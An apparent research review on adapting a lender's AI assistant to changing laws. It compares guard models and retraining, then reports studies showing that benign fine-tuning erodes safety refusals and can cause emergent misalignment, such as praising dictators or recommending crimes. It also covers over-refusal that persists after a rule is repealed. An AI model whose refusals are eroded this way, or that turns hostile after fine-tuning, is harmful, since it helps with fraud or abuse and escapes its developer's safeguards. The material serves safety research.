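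The lender also has to test after every edit to the text, but retraining requires broader tests because it can change answers unrelated to the new rule. If we assume that one retraining takes ten working days and one revision of the text takes two, the totals are 120 and 24 working days a year. Using a single set of weights for all three jurisdictions would require more testing, because the lender would have to retest all three sets of rules after each change, for a total of 36 rounds a year.

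Changing the base model adds to the difference, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. A lender that changes its base model twice a year has to retrain three adapters each time, which adds six runs to the twelve. The lender can use a written policy unchanged with a new guard model, though it should still test how the new model applies it.

### Four ways to change a rule

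The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Takes effect | How it fails | What to retest | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | In days or weeks | The model learns the rule only partly, or other behaviour changes | The new rule, the old rules, general ability and the developer's safety training | Return to earlier weights, which also removes every later change |
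| Swap an adapter | In minutes if the adapter is ready | As for retraining, or a branch loads the wrong adapter | The same list, for one jurisdiction | Reload the old adapter |
| Edit the run-time instructions | In hours | The model follows the instructions unreliably | Behaviour under the whole instruction text | Restore the old text |
| Edit the guard model's policy | In hours | The guard misses violations or blocks lawful work | The guard's verdicts under the whole policy | Restore the old text |

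The differences in speed shown in the table matter less when a legislature passes a law months before it takes effect, because the lender can train and test an adapter in the meantime and load it on the day. A court judgment or a regulator's order may leave no time for that, and then only the two text edits are fast enough.

Editing the instructions is the easiest change to make, but it may be a weak one. In the PolicyAlign tests, a policy in the prompt prevented only about half as many violations as training did. A guard model works whether or not the main model follows its instructions, so it can catch some of the violations they fail to prevent. But if the assistant's answer mixes a lawful ranking with a guess about religion, the guard can only block the answer or send it back, which delays the loan officer.

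### How a guard model applies a policy it was not trained on

Older guard models are classifiers trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without ever being given the policy itself. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining.

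OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model in versions of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, receives the policy along with the material to be checked. For the lender, one check would go like this:

1. The lender's software puts the policy and the loan officer's request into a single input. It can include the assistant's answer as well.
2. The guard model generates its reasoning. The policy forbids guesses about national origin, the officer wants to know which applicants were probably born abroad, and the files don't state a birthplace, so an answer would require a guess.
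3. It gives a verdict.
4. The lender's software acts on the verdict. It may block the request, let it through or refer it to a compliance officer.

This works with an unfamiliar policy because developers train the guard on many different policies. The same text can break one and comply with another, so a model that ignored the policy would often get the verdict wrong. The guard therefore learns the general task of comparing a text with a rule. OpenAI began work on its internal version by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the company trained Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, by writing sets of easily confused policies and having a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one.

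Shieldstral also skips the written reasoning. The lender phrases its rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this request ask for a guess about national origin?", and the model compares its raw scores for the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2.0 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 0.5, the score is 0.82. The lender could block everything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person. This method is quick, but it doesn't give the compliance officer an explanation for the score.

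Written reasoning is easier to review, but it doesn't reliably show why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### How accurate are these guards?

OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the verdict was right under every one of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5-thinking, a much more capable general model at the time, scored 43.2%, and the gpt-oss models that OpenAI built the safeguard models from scored about 32%. The extra training helped, but more than half of the results still contained at least one mistake. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each test,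 so readers can't work out an error rate for a single policy.

On two public test sets with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, both sizes had F1 scores of between 79% and 83%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really break the policy, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

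OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches. To save computing, it uses small classifiers to pick out what deserves a closer look.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, is much smaller, at 4 billion parameters, and can work with or without written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that, on a test with custom policies, reasoning raised the model's score from 0.84 to 0.85 for finance and from 0.86 to 0.89 for tax. On another test, reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73. NVIDIA also ran the model on ordinary questions, which it assumed were all harmless, and the model flagged 6% of those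 about scanned documents. At that rate, a lender whose staff send 1,000 harmless requests a day would get about 60 false alarms.

Capital One, an American bank, has built its own guard model. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is based on a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and writes out its reasoning only for policies it classifies as difficult. The researchers tested it on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of its training.

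| Model | F1 on held-out policies (%) | Average seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard without reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard with reasoning where needed | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8 | 3.9 |

The best result came from Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose open-weight model with no special training as a guard. The gap is too small to matter, but the result suggests that a lender could start with a general model it already runs. Any bias in the comparison probably favours AdaGuard, because the same process produced its training data and the test. The study measured the delays on four A100 processors, which are several years old, and averaged them over all its tests.

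Developers promote newer guards mainly as cheaper and faster. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents an open-weight model that answers many policy questions in one pass, so extra questions add little cost. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of how well models follow the criteria they receive. CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 but was at least 250 times as expensive. Llama Guard 4, which sorts content into a fixed list of categories, scored 0.045. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes PolicyLM, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, as fast enough for live chat.

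Most of these tests use short, separate rules, but a lender's policy will have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find every rule that a conversation breaks. At the first level, the rules are independent. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as requiring written consent only in certain cases. The third rewrites the policy using the concepts of a fictional framework, so models can't rely on their training to know what the terms mean.

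| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly identified (%) | Independent rules | With exceptions | New framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These figures look worse than they are, because one wrong verdict makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The policies with exceptions have about 29 rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 29 right in only 41% of conversations. That is close to what gpt-oss-safeguard achieved when it judged one rule at a time. A lender that only needs to know whether to block a request could tolerate some confusion about which of several rules the request broke.

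The difference between 2.0% and 42.3% is the most useful result for anyone writing a policy. In the one-rule tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the model each rule together with its relevant exceptions, so it didn't have to search the whole document for them. The lender can do the same by running a separate check for each rule and its exceptions. It would then need 29 checks instead of one, which makes the cheap guards attractive.

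### From regulations to rules

Someone still has to turn each new law into rules of this kind. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated most of that work for 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. They gave GPT-5 one article at a time, in the original language, and had it list the conduct the article prohibits. A second step split compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the results into categories. The process produced 157 rules from the Chinese sources and 10 from Turkey's draft bill.

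The process is fairly stable. When Zhao and colleagues repeated it five times in each of five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning, and legal professionals rated samples of the output 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source. But the division into rules is partly arbitrary, and the EU AI Act became 40 rules in Spanish, 41 in Dutch and 45 in Italian. The prompt asks only for prohibitions, so a lender that must record a trait in one country and must not record it in another would need to check that the rules include the requirement to record it.

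Language models generated about 51,000 test and training items from these rules. Most are requests. Some break a rule openly, some disguise the violation as routine professional work, and others are lawful but mention the same subjects. The items also include a set of answers used only for testing. Five models labelled each item, and Zhao and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. Individual human annotators matched those labels 81.6% of the time, and 72.6% for answers.

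A 7-billion-parameter version of BabelGuard, the guard model trained on this material, accepts rules at run time. Given the relevant rule, it had an F1 score of 0.97 on open requests, 0.90 on disguised requests and 0.66 on answers, compared with 0.85, 0.84 and 0.61 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. BabelGuard should have had an advantage because it was trained on the same rules, but it still missed about half of the answers that broke a rule. This is a serious weakness for a lender that wants to check what its assistant writes.

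To simulate an amendment, Zhao and colleagues held back a random 10% of the rules from the first stage of training. They added these rules in a short second stage, mixed with about five old examples for each earlier rule so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier ones. The table shows the results for the held-back rules at each stage.

| F1 on the held-back rules | Open requests | Disguised requests | Answers |
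|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, without the rule's text | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Before the update, with the rule's text | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| After training on the rule, with its text | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Supplying the text raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75, and training on the rule raised it to about 0.85. The model performed about as well on the older rules as on the new ones, so it hadn't improved on the new rules by getting worse on the old. This suggests that when a rule changes without notice, the lender can put the new text into the guard's policy the same day, accept somewhat worse performance, and decide later whether the rule is important and permanent enough to train in.

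An entirely new legal regime is harder for the guard than the held-back rules were. Those rules came from the same documents as the other 90%, so the model had already trained on neighbouring articles with the same definitions and style. A country's first AI law may define "profiling" differently, divide duties among parties that the old law didn't recognise, and leave terms open until a court interprets them. The guard then has to work out a rule's purpose without related examples. Zhao and colleagues call this an open problem, and the SafePyramid results also suggest that it is difficult. Moving the same kind of policy into an unfamiliar, fictional framework cut the one-rule-at-a-time score from 42.3% to 8.0%. Real legislation is less unfamiliar than that framework, so the drop in practice should be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

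### When a rule is repealed

Suppose New York forbids lenders from using ZIP codes to rank applicants. A lender trains its assistant to refuse such requests, and two years later the state repeals the rule. The lender deletes the rule from its written policy, but the weights haven't changed, so the assistant may keep refusing. This over-refusal is easy to overlook, because loan officers are used to it and an ordinary safety test would count it as a success.

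One of the two documents behind BabelSafe's English rules for the United States is Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zhao and colleagues say that their sources differ in legal status and aren't all binding.

The BabelGuard experiments didn't test what happens when a rule is repealed, but two of their results bear on it. With no policy text, the finished model still flagged 98% of open violations and 92% of disguised ones. Before the update, it had flagged only 65% of open and 56% of disguised violations of the held-back rules without their text. Presumably, much of the 65% came from requests that look dangerous whatever the policy says. The higher rates after the update suggest that the model keeps enforcing a rule it has trained on after the text is removed. This is an inference, and the size of the effect is uncertain because the two versions of the model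 were tested on different sets of rules.

If it is right, training a guard on the lender's own rules makes the guard apply them more accurately, but the lender can no longer switch a rule off by deleting a sentence. NVIDIA seems to have anticipated a related problem, since in its example of a custom policy it tells the guard to apply the policy while "ignoring any previous policies you know about". The lender would have to test whether such an instruction fully overrides what is in the weights.

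The lender can remove a rule from its main model in several ways, though none is as simple as deleting a line of text. It can go back to the weights from before the rule, but it would also lose any amendments trained in since then. A separate adapter for each rule would avoid that, though adapters can interfere with each other when a model uses several at once. The lender can also train the model again on postcode requests with full answers, which requires another round of training and testing. Whichever it chooses, it can use the old test set to check that the assistant now carries out the requests it had to decline before the repeal.

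### Rules that still justify training

Training remains the best choice where an outside check can't run or be enforced. A loan officer may visit clients with an offline laptop that has enough memory for only one model. Shieldstral is small for a guard, but Mistral still specifies a processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, on top of what the assistant needs. The lender may also give its model to independent brokers who run it on their own machines. It can ask them to install a guard but can't make sure they leave it on.

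A guard also can't detect violations of some rules. When a surname alone changes an applicant's rank, a guard that checks one exchange at a time can't detect the bias. The lender has to correct the model or change how the software presents the files, for example by removing the names. Other rules describe how to respond well, such as offering a ranking by income when an officer asks for one by birthplace. A guard can block the ranking by birthplace, but the main model has to offer the alternative.

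For everything else, the choice depends mainly on how long the rule is likely to last and how widely it applies. The ban on inferring religion or national origin is a good candidate for the weights, because the lender wants it in all three jurisdictions and has little reason to expect a repeal. The lender can also put the ban in the guard's policy as a second check. The wording of a notice to rejected applicants in Texas, or a list of documents that French branches may request, should stay in the text, as should any rule that a court is still considering.

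## What does adaptation do to the developer's safety training?

When the lender trains the assistant not to infer religion or national origin, it changes weights that also encode the developer's safety training. This may unintentionally weaken that training, even if the lender's examples contain nothing harmful. The adapted model may then help with requests that the original declined, such as forging a payslip.

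Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on ordinary data with no harmful content or intent, can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A similar collection called Dolly had somewhat smaller effects.

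Llama was trained with the officially recommended settings, so reckless settings don't explain the result, although more aggressive ones generally made it worse. Refusals weakened most consistently for requests about economic harm, malware, political campaigning and fraud, the last of which is an obvious worry for a lender.

Both models are now old, but later studies have found the same effect in newer ones. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data, the amount of training and the model.

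### Ordinary data with very different effects

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, before and after fine-tuning. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

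The type of data made the largest difference. Three of the five datasets paired instructions, either general or about coding, with helpful answers. The other two consisted of narrow tasks (school mathematics problems and medical exam questions). Harmful compliance rose by 10 points or more in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on narrow tasks. All three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on mathematics.

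The effect also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests as released and with 34% to 59% after adapter training on instructions, while Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If the lender retrains its assistant with the same data and settings, it can't assume that the new version is as safe as the last.

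An assistant trained to extract income figures from payslips resembles the mathematics case, while one trained on thousands of helpful conversations resembles the instruction collections. The lender's policy examples don't exactly match either, because many of them are refusals.

The amount of training and the number of weights it changes also matter. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, changing either all the weights or only a low-rank adapter.

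| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Changing all the weights did general damage that a lender would notice. With 5,000 examples, the model scored little better than random guessing on the knowledge test. The adapter training in the last row is more worrying for a company, because the model lost only about three points on general knowledge while its unsafe answers rose sevenfold. A lender that checked only whether the assistant still knew its subject would probably approve it. The same training had much less effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 9.1%.

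These runs went through the examples five times, so gentler training might do less harm. But Cao and colleagues used a lower learning rate when they changed all the weights of two models, and those models still complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

### Models trained for a profession

Companies seldom train on Alpaca. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used public datasets from medicine, law and finance, which are closer to what a company might use. Paramkusham trained only adapters, on up to 15,000 examples per field, including exam questions, contract clauses and questions about personal finance. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that two safety-trained models did not refuse, averaged over three runs.

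| Harmful requests not refused (%) | As released | After medicine | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The average rise was 3.3 points, including further runs in which Paramkusham added misleading text to the training data. A third model, TinyLlama, had refused nothing before the training, so it had almost no safety behaviour to lose. An earlier version of the study reported that legal training had raised Llama's figure to 70%, but most of that came from a fault in the software that detects refusals.

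The finance results are fairly reassuring for the lender, since the failure rate rose by less than 3 points in both models. But the models are far smaller than those most companies would choose for such an assistant, and the test counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, even if the answer is useless. Finance training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions by about 6 points and raised Llama's by 2.

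*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models that people use with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

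Seven of the 14 medical models broke them less often than their counterparts. On average the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.451). The average also hides differences between families:

- The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts.
- Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe.
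- Google's MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion parameters but safer with 27 billion.

The study compared finished models, so it can't show which part of UltraMedical's training helped. It also had limited room to detect harm from medical training, because many of the original models already carried out most of the harmful instructions. The Llama family, on which many of the medical models are based, had an average violation rate of 80.7%.

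Still, UltraMedical is evidence that specialised training need not weaken a model's safety. Some of Cao and colleagues' narrow-task training also made models slightly safer. Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training on mathematics or medicine, and at most 1.0% afterwards. PolicyAlign also made models safer, as it was designed to.

### Why refusals weaken

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that adaptation might weaken safety training through catastrophic forgetting or through a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, but they didn't test either explanation.

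If forgetting were the whole explanation, a fine-tuned model should no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes. A probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside a model as it processes a request and gives a score for how harmful the request is. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. To measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of request, they used

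$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

They then divided $d'$ after fine-tuning by $d'$ before it. A ratio of 1 means the probe separates the requests as well as it did before fine-tuning.

At the last token of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few formatting tokens follow the request, and the model produces the first word of its answer at the last of them. At that final token, the median was 0.87 in versions that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that had lost many of them.

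For example, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at that last token in the original Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. After mathematics training, the request scored 1.01 and the model refused. After Alpaca training, it scored 0.52 and the model complied.

So the information that a request is harmful mostly survives fine-tuning, but it has less influence on how the answer begins. Probes can't prove this drop in influence, because they show what information is present, not what the model uses, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. On requests from sources the probes had not been fitted to, the median at the end of the request was also lower, at 0.84 in the versions with weakened refusals.

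Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see which first words of a reply it made likely. After fine-tuning, words that begin a refusal still became more likely through the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more. Copying the last layer's state from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word in any model of this kind. Better evidence against forgetting is that a few safety examples restored the refusals, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what is harmful.

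Forgetting may still contribute when there is a lot of training. Guo and colleagues suspect it did in the runs with 5,000 examples, where general knowledge also declined.

The first words of an answer matter so much because safety training seems to act mainly on them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its answers with the first words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had learned in pre-training that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions.

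Safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a model's answers. When Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the token probabilities of models with and without safety training, they found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. Any later training that makes a helpful opening more likely can undo much of the effect, since the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

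Their own fine-tuning experiments used harmful data, but Guo and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. The resulting model answered 59.6% of harmful requests unsafely, but only 2.1% when they started its answers with a refusal. In a version with much less extra safety training, the same opening reduced unsafe answers only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so changes to the first words of an answer don't fully explain the loss of safety.

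**Shared weights.** Safety and the new task use many of the same weights. For a small update, the effect on a refusal is approximately

$$\Delta \ln p(\text{refusal}) \approx g \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ lists how much training changes each weight, and $g$ lists how strongly the log-probability of a refusal responds to each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on payslips moves the weights in whatever direction makes the model better at reading payslips. If the sum happens to be negative, refusals become less likely, even though no training example mentioned them.

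Fine-tuning examples that conflict with safety training make the damage worse, but removing them leaves most of it. Some researchers had blamed the damage on a few unusual examples that push the weights strongly against safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on a random 100. When they chose the examples using another measure of conflict, the figure was 66.7%.

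A more general explanation is that refusals are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply a model's refusals responded to small changes in part of its last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, refusals responded 11.2 times as sharply as before, while answers to science questions responded only 1.2 times as sharply. This fits their finding that refusals collapsed while knowledge declined more slowly. They made these measurements on mid-sized models, and larger ones may behave differently.

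Every example in a dataset like Alpaca pairs a request with an immediate helpful answer, so a model trained on it may learn to comply in general as well as learn the content. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when the examples reward the model for answering requests it would have refused.

To test this, they made four versions of 100 harmless requests, with the same helpful answers in each. The versions differed only in how the requests were worded, which changed how many of them Llama-3.1-8B refused before training. They trained a copy of the model on each version and measured the harmfulness of each copy's answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

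| Training requests refused at first (%) | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 1.62 |
| 49 | 1.72 |
| 88 | 2.03 |

The original model scored 1.01, and training on the requests in their original wording left it at 1.00. The answers were identical throughout, so the difference must come from how the model reacted to the requests. But each score comes from a single training run, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.72 could be chance.

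In a larger experiment with three models and 1,000 examples, training of this kind raised the average to between 2.1 and 2.8, compared with about 4.7 for openly harmful training data. A content filter flagged none of the 1,000 examples as harmful, so a company that screened its data this way would get no warning. The effect extended to harmful requests only if the model had refused many of the training requests before training and could not learn to answer them in a narrower way, such as by ignoring one recognisable feature.

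Wang and colleagues also disagree with Cao and colleagues about the effect of training on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues found that training on Alpaca barely changed the safety of three models. Cao and colleagues found that it raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 of their adapter runs, which covered seven models. Wang and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the two studies also differ in their training settings and measures of harm. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

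These explanations are compatible. Training that rewards compliance changes the shared weights, which mainly affects the first words of the reply. With enough training, forgetting adds to this effect.

### Refusals worth losing

The compliance explanation is a problem for the lender, which has good reason to train the model to answer some requests it refuses. If the assistant won't list applicants who haven't sent proof of address, the natural fix is to train it on such requests paired with full answers. That resembles the training that made models less safe in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, although the lender's data would also include refusals of real profiling requests.

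Some of the refusals that disappear are over-refusals, and losing them is an improvement. Cao and colleagues tested the original models on harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe classified 47% to 83% of these requests as harmful when applied at the last token before the answer, but only 1% to 6% when applied at the end of the request. The reading just before the answer seems to reflect the model's inclination to refuse, and it is the one that fell after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore probably removes unnecessary refusals along with necessary ones, but none of these studies measured the proportions.

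The test requests vary in how harmful they are. After Alpaca training, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites, which some marketing departments use, but it still refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud. A rise in "harmful compliance" can include both answers that a company wouldn't mind and instructions for robbing a bank.

A model that refuses more often isn't always safer. Across the 72 models Nakao and Takemoto studied, how often a model carried out harmful instructions was not significantly related to how often it refused harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions that carried out harmful instructions least often tended to refuse more harmless ones.

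### Emergent misalignment

Besides making a model answer requests it should refuse, fine-tuning can make it give hostile or unethical answers to innocent questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines this as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, where both the questions and the content of the answers fall outside the subject of the training. For example, a model trained on bad code meets this definition if it starts recommending crimes, but not if it only writes bad code.

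In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore apparently depended on what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering, rather than on the code itself.

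*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers a mechanism for this. A model learns from its pre-training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. The study found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of directions in the model's internal states. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they directly test whether the directions cause misalignment.

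Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and reported that stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies greatly between questions, so the same model can look very misaligned or hardly misaligned depending on the questions chosen.

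A model's size alone doesn't determine whether further training will make it misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. This is the most relevant of the experiments for a lender, but the bad advice was chosen to cause misalignment.

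The same is true of the other experiments, so a company can't use their percentages to estimate how likely the effect is with ordinary data. It is probably unlikely if the examples are accurate and well-intentioned. The security-course result supports this, since a legitimate purpose removed most of the effect even though the code was insecure. The lender's policy examples, which show an assistant politely declining to guess someone's religion, should carry little of this risk.

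The lender's archives could be more dangerous. Suppose it also trains the assistant on ten years of sales calls, in which staff sometimes talked customers into loans they couldn't afford. Those calls resemble the risky financial advice, even though nobody chose them to make the model misaligned. A test limited to lending might not reveal the problem, because emergent misalignment, by definition, appears in answers about other subjects.

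## Can the developer's safeguards be kept or restored?

A company can often keep most of the developer's safety training by choosing its training examples carefully, changing how the model trains, or repairing the model afterwards. Some of the best results come from showing the model harmful requests again during training, together with the refusals it should keep. This usually makes the model slightly less accurate on the new task and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The extra refusals matter to the lender, because it may have adapted the model partly to get rid of such refusals.

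### Choosing the training examples

If some examples damage safety more than others, the lender could remove the worst before it trains. A content filter won't find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, instead score each example by the direction in which it would move the weights:

1. They compare the original model's weights with those of a safer copy and an unsafe copy. This gives a safety direction and a danger direction for each table of weights.
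2. They calculate how a single training step on one example would change each table.
3. They compare that change with both directions and add up the results.

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left[\cos\!\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_m^{\text{danger}}\big) - \cos\!\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_m^{\text{safety}}\big)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the example, $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change to table $m$, and $V_m$ is one of the two directions. The cosine is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A table with cosines of 0.05 for danger and −0.01 for safety adds 0.06 to the risk.

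To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions that had weakened refusals in earlier studies. They then trained separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the least risky.

| Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk group | 71.3 | 79.8 | 45.3 |
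| Second | 29.5 | 57.3 | 14.7 |
| Third | 10.2 | 37.5 | 5.5 |
| Fourth | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Lowest-risk group | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter one, so a lender could do the scoring on a small model, which takes less compute. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because each model trained on its examples ten times at a learning rate chosen to cause strong damage.

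The main results don't include task accuracy or over-refusal, so it isn't clear whether the low-risk examples teach a task as well as the high-risk ones. The lender may also need some of the high-risk examples. Examples that answer requests the model used to refuse would probably be scored as high-risk, since such examples did the most damage in the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments.

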